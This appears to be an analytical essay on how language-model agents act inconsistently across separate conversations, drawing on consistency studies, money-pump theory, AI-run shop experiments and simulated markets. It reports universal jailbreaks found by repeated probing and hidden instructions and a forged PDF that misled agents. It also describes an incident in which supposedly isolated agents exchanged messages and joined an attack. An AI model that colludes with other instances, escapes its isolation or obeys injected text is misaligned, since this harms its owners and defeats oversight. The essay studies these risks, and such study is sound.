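Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 scores close to 1 even though it almost never goes far wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. The critique also argues that in most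 of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". The critics' main point matters for coherence arguments because a very capable agent could pursue one goal in every context and still make a few random mistakes.

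Conversely, a model's answers can conflict even without random variation. In the experiment on prices, Ford and colleagues averaged away most of the variation, and the conflicts remained. An owner who ran every query many times would get steadier prices that still conflicted with each other.

### Does next-word prediction rule out coherence?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that next-word prediction conflicts with coherent agency. A coherent agent chooses an action for its expected value, while a language model produces words because they are likely to follow the text so far. A change in the text can make different words likely without changing the value of any option.

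The effects of language and position fit this argument well. Translating a question into French changes which number is likely to come next, but it doesn't change the inconvenience. Perfect coherence is also, in a sense, impossible for a model that draws its words at random. Buchanan and Foster point out that the standard method gives every possible next word some probability, so the model will occasionally name an option it scores as worse.

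But their results also count against a strong version of the argument. In the portfolio task, the scores that determine the next word closely followed a formula for the value of each portfolio. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both. Predicting the next word leads to the same choice as valuing the options if training makes the better option's letter the likelier next word.

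Within a single prompt, each option has one score, so the scores give a consistent ranking. But next-word prediction does not guarantee that the scores in one prompt will agree with those in another, so consistency across contexts has to come from training or from some other check on the model's answers.

General improvements in capability may not be enough to make models consistent. The leading models did much better than small ones at meeting deadlines, but in the price experiment Claude Opus 4.8 favoured opposite offers more often than any other model, including several that were probably much less capable.

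### Has anyone run a money pump on a model?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, measures a model's inconsistency by calculating, without any actual trading, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its predictions. In one check, the model gives the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the probability that it won't. In another, it answers two differently worded versions of the same question.

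The score is calculated as if the forecasts were prices that move as the trader bets. If p is the forecast that the event will happen and q is the forecast that it won't, the guaranteed profit under a logarithmic scoring rule is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). Consistent forecasts, such as 60% and 40%, give a profit of zero. Forecasts of 60% and 60% give about 0.04. GPT-4o mini's average score on news questions was 0.036, slightly less than in that example.

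The researchers also built ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit. They applied it to the event-and-opposite check up to four times. The percentages in the table are the share of cases they counted as violations.

| Adjustments | Average profit, event and opposite | Violations, event and opposite | Violations, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 43% | 27% |
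| One | 0.012 | 33% | 36% |
| Two | 0.007 | 22% | 23% |
| Three | 0.004 | 11% | 16% |
| Four | 0.004 | 9% | 17% |

The first adjustment made the model more consistent on opposite questions but raised violations on reworded ones. After four adjustments, violations of both kinds had fallen. The method brings related forecasts together and changes them to fit each other, so it reduces inconsistency by linking contexts that were isolated. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may have very different scores.

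None of the experiments described here ran a money pump across separate conversations. To do that, a researcher would have to record what the model held at the end of one conversation, offer it the next swap in a new conversation, and deduct each payment from a shared account. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could take money from an owner whose model makes circular choices, but they only recorded the choices. Ford and colleagues asked for prices but made no trades, and Paleka and colleagues calculated a profit but did not collect it.

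A model's answers to questions may not predict its behaviour in real trades. An agent might say that one hotel is worth $50 more than another and still refuse to pay $50 to switch a booking to the better one. A persuasive seller might also get it to accept a swap that its stated prices would rule out.

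## Do users and other AI agents link a deployed system's contexts?

In ordinary use, a model's conversations can look as isolated from each other as they are in consistency tests. *1a3orn's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on AI, describes Claude 3.7 and o3, two models from 2025, as "causally unconnected between users".

The people who deal with a deployed model can link its contexts even when the model can't. They remember what they asked it last week, keep notes and talk to each other. A supplier that sells to ten instances of one purchasing agent can keep a single record of all ten.

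### Asking again

Suppose a user repeatedly asks a model for something it is supposed to refuse, starting a new conversation each time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the user has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. One success is enough, because the user can keep the answer.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
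|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model fails a tenth as often, getting past it takes about ten times as many attempts. Someone who can try without limit will still eventually succeed unless the failure rate is zero.

The table assumes that each attempt is independent. If the model's answer depended only on the wording, repeating a request in the same words would not help, and the user would have to rephrase it. Real models' answers vary both between identical requests and with the wording, so a user can exploit either kind of inconsistency. A user who learns from each refusal will do better than the table shows. The developer can lower the user's odds by linking the conversations, watching for strings of refused requests, and suspending the account.

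Bales's doubt that anyone will try to exploit an AI system's inconsistencies has little force for a deployed system. A forum post, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, points out that ChatGPT is open to the internet and that some of its 100 million users (it now has many more) are deliberately trying to break it. If one user in a million made 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, about 63 of those 100 people would succeed. Such users have the motive and the means, and they can learn the system's preferences by asking. The post says it is harder to see where such pressure would come from if a single AI system had no rivals, but that competition between several systems could plausibly supply it.

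### How long official testers need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models hold up against people who try to get round their safeguards. Its first public report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is based on two years of testing, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report found "universal jailbreaks" in every system AISI tested. These are techniques that override the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request.

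A universal jailbreak links contexts more thoroughly than repeated lucky attempts do, because someone who finds one can use it in any conversation and share it with others until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The 1% in the example no longer applies to attempts that use the jailbreak, because they aren't independent of the attempt that found it.

Finding these techniques is getting harder, at least for some requests. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and its experts needed 40 times as long to get past the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who co-wrote the AISI report, says his team needed about 5 hours to get a narrow set of biological requests past one model's safeguards,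 but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the improvement to the effort and money developers put into safeguards rather than to more capable models.

These times measure how long an expert takes to find a technique, not how often a refused request succeeds when an ordinary user repeats it, so the 1% is only an illustration. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, the times show that, for systems released up to 2025, a skilled person working across many conversations could get what the model would normally refuse in one.

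### Is this a cost of incoherence?

When a model refuses a request 99 times and then complies, it loses nothing and the user gets what they wanted, but the developer and the public are harmed. Consistency alone wouldn't prevent this, since a model that always complied would be perfectly consistent and far more dangerous. If the aim is to keep something secret or safe, the problem is that the model complies at all, and a coherence argument gives no reason to keep the refusal rather than the compliance.

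Inconsistency matters even when the average compliance rate stays the same. Suppose there are 100 forbidden topics. Model P always answers questions on one of them and never on the other 99. Model Q has a 1% chance of answering each time someone asks about any of them. A user who asks about every topic once gets one answer from P and, on average, one from Q. A user who asks about every topic 100 times still gets answers on only one topic from P, but on about 63 topics from Q.

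The two models would get the same score on an evaluation that used each question once. Q is much worse in use, because its inconsistency lets a persistent user turn a low rate into a high one by asking again. The inconsistency is therefore harmful by the developer's standard. This harm depends on someone linking the conversations, which is consistent with the argument for harmlessness, but a user needs only patience to link them.

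The same arithmetic applies to refunds. If a shop's AI assistant wrongly grants one request in five, a customer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting a refund.

### A market of AI buyers and sellers

When a company's agent buys or sells, the other party can benefit from its mistakes. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, tests how current models cope in a simulated market. Some agents act for customers and others for businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one.

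Each customer wants between one and three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is worth twice the average price of the items if it includes everything the customer wants, and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who pays $9 for a suitable meal that usually costs $10 gains $11. The agents' instructions were to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of search results reduced performance further. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

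The researchers think part of the reason is that every model they tested tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. The first offer won in 60% to 100% of cases and the third rarely won, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most conditions. The effect was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, with the first offer winning 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Accepting whichever offer arrives first fits the definition of cross-context incoherence. Suppose two restaurants offer the same meal, one for $12 and the other for $9. The agent pays $12 if that offer arrives first and $9 if the other does. No ranking of the two offers produces both choices, and the customer gave no instruction to value speed. If the order is random, the customer overpays by $1.50 on average. If the more expensive restaurant buys a faster computer and always answers first, the customer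 overpays by $3 every time.

The more expensive restaurant only has to respond quickly in every conversation. It doesn't need to know what the agent chose yesterday or carry anything over from one sale to the next. Rival sellers can protect an inconsistent buyer by undercutting each other, but only if the buyer looks at their offers.

Accepting the first good offer often saves a busy person time, but these agents had no deadline and would have lost little by waiting for the other offers.

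Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest businesses, which put fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions into their descriptions. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and hidden instructions often led them to pay only the dishonest businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

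But Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that, in some conditions, accepted the first offer every time. A model can be hard to deceive and still choose what to buy based on the irrelevant order in which offers arrive, so a developer who tested only for deception would have missed this problem.

No agent on either side of the market learned from earlier sales, so we can't tell from the experiment whether sellers would discover that speed earns them more than quality. Real businesses keep sales records and would have good reason to check them for this.

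### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

For *Project Vend* in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to make it misbehave.

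The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came after Claudius bought many metal cubes, which had become fashionable in the office, and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius often quoted prices without doing any research. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. The order would have earned up to $85, so the shop passed up an easy profit in one conversation while selling at a loss in others.

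Discounts provide the clearest case of customers linking contexts. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and other people then cited those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because about 99% of customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

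Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was evidently much more likely to give in to haggling.

### Inconsistent values, false beliefs and generosity

Most of the shop's losses have explanations other than incoherence. A useful test is whether an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could have made the same mistake.

A shop that buys a cube and sells it below cost ends where it started but with less money, which looks like a two-step money pump. If Claudius knew what it had paid, its buying and selling prices would conflict. But it often hadn't checked the cost, and a consistent agent that didn't know the cost could have set the same price. In that case, telling Claudius what it paid should stop the loss.

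Anthropic tried this in a second phase, which it describes in another report, *Project Vend* (2025). The inventory system always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and added other tools, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from showing the cost.

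In the second phase, Claudius also had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash running on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which meant giving up the full price of an item. It refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

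This looks like inconsistent valuation. A ten-dollar discount and a ten-dollar refund leave the shop with the same amount of money, but the agents became strict about discounts and generous with refunds. Some customers may have had good reason for a refund, such as a faulty item, but it is hard to see why such cases would have tripled. A customer who noticed the difference could have asked for a refund instead of a discount.

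Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, part of the loss didn't come from incoherence. An agent that cared more about pleasing customers than about profit in every conversation would have stable preferences, but the wrong ones for a shopkeeper. Its owner would lose money even though the agent was no worse off by its own standard.

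Other failures came from false beliefs. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted the same way, and Claudius believed it. Soon afterwards it announced that a member of staff had been elected its chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to intervene. Later, an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An agent with consistent preferences but the same beliefs could have made either mistake.

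Some employees tried something closer to a true money pump by asking to buy gold bars below the market price for arbitrage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop buys a bar for $100 and sells it to an employee for $90, and the employee resells it for $100. The shop ends up with no gold, as before, and $10 less, and the employee can come back the next day. The market links the shop's choices because the shop can always buy another bar there and the employee can always resell it. Anthropic reports attempts but no completed sale.

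### Later rounds

In late 2025, Anthropic handed the set-up over to journalists. *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025) quotes the Journal's account that the machine in its newsroom lost hundreds of dollars and gave away a PlayStation. Futurism's *King Claudius* says the team stopped the test after three weeks. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page records that the agent repeatedly set prices to zero.

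Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes how a journalist showed Claudius a forged PDF in which the stated purpose of the business was to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's employees. The forgery was one cause of the collapse in profits that followed. If the document had been genuine, giving things away would have been a reasonable policy, so a consistent but gullible agent might have done the same. Anthropic suggested another possible cause, that the agent had filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

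Some of Andon Labs' later projects wasted money, with no sign that anyone had tricked the agents. In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna handles stock, prices, hiring and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

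These are planning errors, and none of them alone shows that the agent's preferences conflict. But they resemble narrow bracketing, since ordering eggs is sensible for most cafés and wasteful only given this café's kitchen. In RetailOwner's *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Andon Labs co-founder Backlund similarly says that Luna can buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff as separate tasks, but that something "more strategic" may be missing.

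The people around these agents also limit the damage from bad decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, so they keep their wages if Luna chooses badly, and Andon Labs, as the principal, carries that risk.

### Losing to a better negotiator

An agent can also do badly against other agents without being inconsistent or deceived. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, and nobody could step in once trading began.

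The market ran four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Across the items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12.

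This gap is between two models, so it doesn't show that either model's own choices conflict. But a company might well use a cheap model for some conversations and an expensive one for others. If both sold from the same stock, a customer who could choose between them would bargain with the cheaper model and save $27 on the bicycle. The company would then have two selling policies for one account, whatever each model's preferences.

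The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. An owner who relies on complaints might therefore take a long time to discover that an agent is losing money.

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed by how well the agent had guessed his taste, but the snowboard's value to him depended on what he already owned. Two instances of a purchasing agent could make the same mistake for a company by both buying the same item, even if each followed the company's preferences exactly.

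### When the instances link themselves

In the cases so far, people or markets have linked the contexts from outside. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August on a July incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

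Agents aren't necessarily isolated just because each starts with its own text, so somebody has to enforce and check their isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A company has more control in tests than it does once customers and suppliers are involved.

The incident also undermines risk estimates that treat instances as independent. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of finding some way round a rule. If they were isolated, we would expect about 12 to find it. If they can pass messages, one discovery could reach all 1,200, and each could then choose whether to use it. A company that correctly measured the 1% in isolated tests would still badly mispredict how many agents would get round the rule when they can communicate.

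Contact between instances can make them more consistent. Agents that exchange messages could compare prices, or notice that one of them is selling what another is about to buy. The three instances that swapped contracts in a circle could have avoided their loss with a single message. But an owner can't count on this benefit from links they don't know about.

### How much of the system does an adversary control?

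The cases differ in how much access the other party had, which affects how consistent an agent needs to be. In an online exchange about 1a3orn's doubts that more capable AI will be more coherent, one researcher described what a superintelligent agent would need to deliver its full economic value. It would have to keep pursuing a goal over a long time, even when other agents control some of what it sees and try, for example, to trick it into emptying its bank account. It wouldn't have to stay coherent against an adversary with full control of the model and its scaffolding (the software and tools around it).

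There are several steps between these two. The table puts each case at the least access that it required.

| What the other party controls | Case |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or nothing on purpose | The café's eggs and the shop's candles |
| Some inputs in one conversation | The forged PDF, the unproven vote, the business that answers first |
| Inputs in many conversations, with notes kept between them | Repeated requests for forbidden output, discounts carried from one customer to the next |
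| Messages or files that other instances read | The July 2026 incident |
| The model, its instructions and its tools | Anthropic's changes to the shop, the four parallel markets |

A shop or purchasing agent has to withstand customers who have one conversation with it and those who have many, because it can't do business without dealing with them. Most of the losses in the shop and market experiments required no access beyond these conversations. An owner can restrict access to shared files and messages, though the July incident suggests that this takes more work than it seems.

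Mainly the developer has full control, and can put a model in the same situation as often as it likes, changing one detail at a time. The researcher in the online exchange gives an example from work on secrets, in which a developer trains a model to deny knowing a fact, such as the result of the 2024 American elections. The researcher guesses that someone who probed the model in enough ways could usually get it to reveal the fact, and sees no reason why smarter models would be much better at hiding it. This guess suggests that an agent could become reliable enough to run a business and still contradict itself under close examination.

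The steps are also less separate than they appear in the table. Anyone can download GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3-4B, two of the models in the Microsoft market, and run them on their own computer. A seller could hold thousands of private conversations with a copy, learn which offers it accepts, and then make one of those offers in a first conversation with a company's agent running the same model. The company's records would show only one ordinary conversation with a stranger, with no earlier ones to link it to.

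## Does memory expose an inconsistent agent or protect it?

A company can give its purchasing agent a record of earlier conversations, so that the agent can check whether a seller's offers are leading it back to where it started. The same record can also create problems for the agent. It lets the agent see what the company owns in each new conversation, so a seller's next offer can start from those holdings. It also preserves false claims and promises that the agent should never have made.

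A record may come too late to prevent a loss. Suppose the academic has paid to swap contract A for C and then C for B, and the dean now offers him A again. He has B and 8 units of money, and he knows from his records that he started with A and 10. But refusing the last swap won't bring back the 2 units, and he would still rather have A and 7 than B and 8. The record is more useful before the next round, because he can work out from it that three more swaps would leave him with A and 4.

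### A rule for options that the agent can't compare

Memory can do more for an agent that has gaps in its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg, or taking one away, doesn't give the agent a preference. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't compare B with either of them.

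The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pair of offers that could leave such an agent worse off.

| Offer | If the agent refuses | If the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First: swap A for B | It keeps A, and the offers end | It holds B and gets the second offer |
| Second: swap B for A-minus | It keeps B | It ends with A-minus |

Nothing in the agent's preferences counts against either swap. If it accepts both, however, it ends with A-minus when it could have kept A.

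Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When the agent swaps A for B, it turns down A. Since it prefers A to A-minus, it must then refuse A-minus, so it keeps B. Keeping B is no sacrifice, because the agent has no preference between B and A-minus.

Suppose the agent flips a coin whenever its preferences and the rule leave the choice open. These are the chances of each result:

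| Final holding | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 50% |
| A-minus | 25% | 0% |

The rule never makes the agent act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent gives up A and then has to choose between B and a third option, C. The rule could make it act against a strict preference only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that knew it would face this choice would have kept A.

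The rule does not help the academic, whose preferences run in a circle. After he swaps A for C, the dean offers him B. The rule forbids B because he likes it less than A, which he gave up. But he prefers B to C, so he would have to act against that preference to obey the rule.

### Following the rule without a record

Suppose two instances of a model act for the same owner in separate conversations. The first swaps A for B. The second finds B in the owner's account, and a seller offers it A-minus. The second instance has no record that the owner used to have A, so it can't apply the rule and may accept.

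The second instance would need only a list of the options that earlier instances gave up across every trade from the account, not a transcript of the first conversation. A shop assistant that kept separate notes on each customer could still end up worse off, because one customer might take A and another might bring back A-minus.

The instance also has to find the right entry in time. If it finds the entry in 80% of cases and flips a coin in the rest, the chance of ending with A-minus falls from 25% to 5%.

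John Wentworth, who also writes about AI agents, suggested a rule that needs no list. The agent trades only when it strictly prefers the new option to what it holds. Under this rule, an instance that holds A refuses B, and an instance that finds B in the account refuses A-minus. Thornley points out that the rule can make the agent miss a gain. If the second offer is A-plus, the egg with an extra dollar, an agent that refuses B never receives that offer and ends with A instead of A-plus. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, he suggests a different rule, which he calls Caprice. It can avoid this mistake only if the agent knows that A-plus may be offered later.

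An isolated instance lacks the record that Thornley's rule requires and cannot see the offers that other instances will receive. Its owner may therefore do better with Wentworth's rule, which gives up some gains but can be applied knowing only what the instance currently holds.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can't be forced into a sure loss, even if it treats every choice as its last. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each option will bring and that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Such an agent can still lose by choosing badly between options it can't compare.

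### Do money-pump arguments assume that agents forget?

Gustafsson's case against incomplete preferences relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. A reader of his book objects, in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, that this amounts to assuming an agent without memory. Someone with circular preferences about pizza toppings could look at the whole series of offers, pick an ending in which nobody has pumped him for money, and refuse any trade that leads elsewhere.

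One respondent agreed that the assumption is unrealistic. The standard theory covers single choices with no past or future. Applying it to a lifetime of choices would mean treating every possible future of the world as a separate outcome, and no agent can predict its effects in that much detail. A second answer was that memory changes the example but doesn't settle whether it makes sense to describe the agent as ranking outcomes at all. On this view, we need rankings without circles to describe any system that chooses by predicting the effects of its choices.

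Gustafsson says that his objection to Thornley's rule applies even if the agent remembers that it once had A. By the second offer, A is gone, and the agent's preferences give it no reason to choose B over A-minus. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he treats the lost chance to keep A as a sunk cost. He also notes that an agent could avoid the loss just as well by filling the gaps in its preferences, so wanting to avoid losses is not enough to justify the rule.

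Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while his own question is what advanced AI systems will do. A system could well follow the rule, since the rule prevents the loss and never conflicts with a strict preference.

Thornley's reply seems stronger from the point of view of a company that owns an agent. The company can adopt the rule before the first offer, when A is still available and there is no sunk cost to ignore. But Gustafsson's principle describes an isolated instance rather well because, whatever rationality requires, the second instance can't consider an option it has no information about.

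### Can a plan replace a memory?

Foresight helps only if the agent has some idea of which trades it will be offered. One critic of Thornley's approach objects that real agents seldom know this. The reply is that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If there is an even chance that someone will offer A-plus for B, and the agent would accept, then swapping A for B gives it an even chance of ending up with A-plus or B.

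An agent can also make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson examines several ways of doing this in *Money-Pump Arguments* and finds problems with all of them:

- An agent that sticks to a plan against its current preference is acting irrationally, in his view.
- If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original preferences were at fault.
- If it makes itself unable to depart from the plan, it is using an option that the original problem did not include, and this option might have a price.

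The last objection matters less in practice, because an owner can often add that option. For example, a company could set its payment software to block any purchase that reverses an earlier one. This would occasionally stop a sensible exchange, but it would work even if the agent remembered nothing.

Gustafsson also discusses a milder approach, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He considers Thornley's rule an example. This approach would block the money pump for incomplete preferences, but not the one for circular preferences. He objects that an agent with no preference between two options does nothing irrational by dropping the plan.

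Under Petersen's more general rule, the agent keeps the acceptable plans among those still open to it, then discards any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. He proves that this keeps an agent with incomplete preferences from ending up with a dominated result, whether it makes a new plan at each step, reasons backwards from the last choice, or commits itself at the start. He illustrates a choice between plans with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, even though it could just as well have gone to the hay.

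In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that once an agent has settled on a plan, it will behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that it may choose differently if it faces the same options again. For example, an agent choosing among A, A-plus and B might take B today and A-plus next time.

Isolated instances can lose money because of this freedom. If the first instance swaps A for B and the second starts afresh with B, the second may swap B for A-minus. Each has followed an acceptable plan, but together they have lost a dollar.

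A policy chosen in advance can therefore replace memory if every instance gets the same policy and it ranks A against B. Suppose the owner tells all instances to treat B as worth $5 more than A. The first instance swaps A for B, and the second keeps B. If the owner ranks A above B instead, the first instance keeps A. Neither policy leads to A-minus, and the instances never need to communicate. *On Money-Pump Arguments* uses a similar idea, called updatelessness, against Gustafsson's principle. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy at the start, so its later choices can depend on options that are no longer available.

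A fixed policy has two drawbacks. The owner must assign values to things it may have no settled view about, and the instances will then act as if its views were complete. The policy also can't include facts that arise later. For example, the owner can decide in advance what a snowboard is worth without knowing that another instance will buy one this morning.

### How AI products remember

OpenAI and Anthropic both added features in 2025 that let their assistants draw on a user's earlier conversations. The underlying models did not start to remember. The software around a model stores text and puts some of it back into the prompt, which it does in three main ways:

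- **Saved notes.** The assistant writes down a fact or preference, such as "prefers aisle seats", and the software includes it in later conversations.
- **Retrieved conversations.** The software searches old conversations for passages that seem relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt.
- **Shared files.** Agents read and write documents in a common folder, so one agent can pick up where another stopped.

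Shared files best suit a company that wants to prevent circular trades, because several instances can use the same list. Saved notes usually belong to one user. Retrieval depends on wording, so a search for "album" might miss an entry about "the wedding photographs".

The evidence that shared information makes choices more consistent is encouraging but indirect. Paleka and colleagues used a program to compare forecasts and correct them. The forecasts became more consistent, although the first adjustment made one kind of inconsistency worse. An agent that is only shown its old answers may not compare them.

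Announcing a decision doesn't guarantee consistency either. Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, soon broke its promise to abolish discount codes. An owner who wants such a decision to last would do better to enforce it in the software that issues the codes.

### When the record is wrong

A shared record can make an agent both more consistent and more wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 2% chance of misreading a supplier's price. If it checks the price separately in each of 1,000 conversations, it will get about 20 of them wrong. If it checks once and saves the result, all 1,000 conversations will use the same price, with a 2% chance that it is wrong. The average number of errors is 20 in both cases, but the second system would get a perfect score on a consistency test even when every answer was wrong.

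Deliberate falsehoods change this comparison. A supplier who deceives one isolated instance gains from one conversation. If that instance saves the false price to a shared file, the supplier could gain from all 1,000 conversations. Agents sometimes believe such falsehoods, as Claudius did. The July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents shows how much can pass between instances once a channel exists.

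The harm depends on what the false entry is about. Suppose someone convinces an agent that it once turned down A-plus. Thornley's rule then forbids it from choosing A, so it will choose B if that is the alternative, even though it can't compare the two. The false entry can't push the agent from A to something strictly worse, because anything worse than A is also worse than A-plus, and the rule forbids that too. If the rule forbids every option, the agent needs some other way to decide. A false price has no such limit, since an agent that believes a $10 part is worth $500 may pay $499 for it.

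Owners can reduce the risk by controlling who writes the record. A payment system can log what the company bought, sold and paid without relying on anything a customer said. The log would show most circular trades but would miss some options that the agent refused, so the agent would still have to record those itself.

### Who has the record?

The effect of memory also depends on whether the other party keeps a record. Suppose an agent can swap A for B for free, but swapping B back for A costs $1. The agent can't compare A and B, even when one comes with an extra dollar, so it decides whether to accept each offer by flipping a coin. Its holdings carry over from one conversation to the next. The table gives its average loss over 1,000 offers.

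| | Counterparties keep no record | Counterparties keep a record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no record | $125 | $250 |
| Agent has an accurate record and follows Thornley's rule | $0 | $0 |

**Only the counterparty remembers.** The counterparty knows which item the agent holds, so it always offers a swap that the agent can make. The agent accepts half the offers on average and loses $1 every four offers. The agent also can't check claims about the past. If a customer says that the agent promised a 25% discount last week, the agent must either believe the customer or risk breaking a real promise. An assistant without memory is in this position when its users keep notes across conversations.

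**Neither remembers.** Counterparties don't know what the agent holds, so half of their offers are for swaps it can't make, which halves the loss. The agent still loses something because its holdings carry over and the fees still apply.

**If only the agent remembers its past choices**, it may swap A for B once but will refuse to pay to swap back. It can also compare prices across sellers who know nothing about each other. The main danger is that it will repeat its mistakes.

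When both the agent and the customer remember their past dealings, the agent still refuses to pay for the return swap, and it can check the customer's claims about earlier promises. But the customer can hold the agent to promises it really made, including foolish ones, and has a reason to get false entries into the agent's record. An agent with an unreliable record may do worse than one with no record.

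A record doesn't help instances that act at the same moment, because none of them has written anything for the others to read. If three instances swap contracts A, B and C with three strangers at noon, their owner will learn about the loss only afterward. To prevent it, the owner would have to give them all the same ranking of the contracts beforehand, or make each one reserve a trade in a shared file before completing it.

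## Does pressure to be coherent make an AI system goal-directed?

An agent that can notice its losses has a reason to remove the inconsistencies behind them, and so does its owner. Some writers on AI risk drew the much larger conclusion that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility and will therefore pursue goals, possibly ones its makers never intended.

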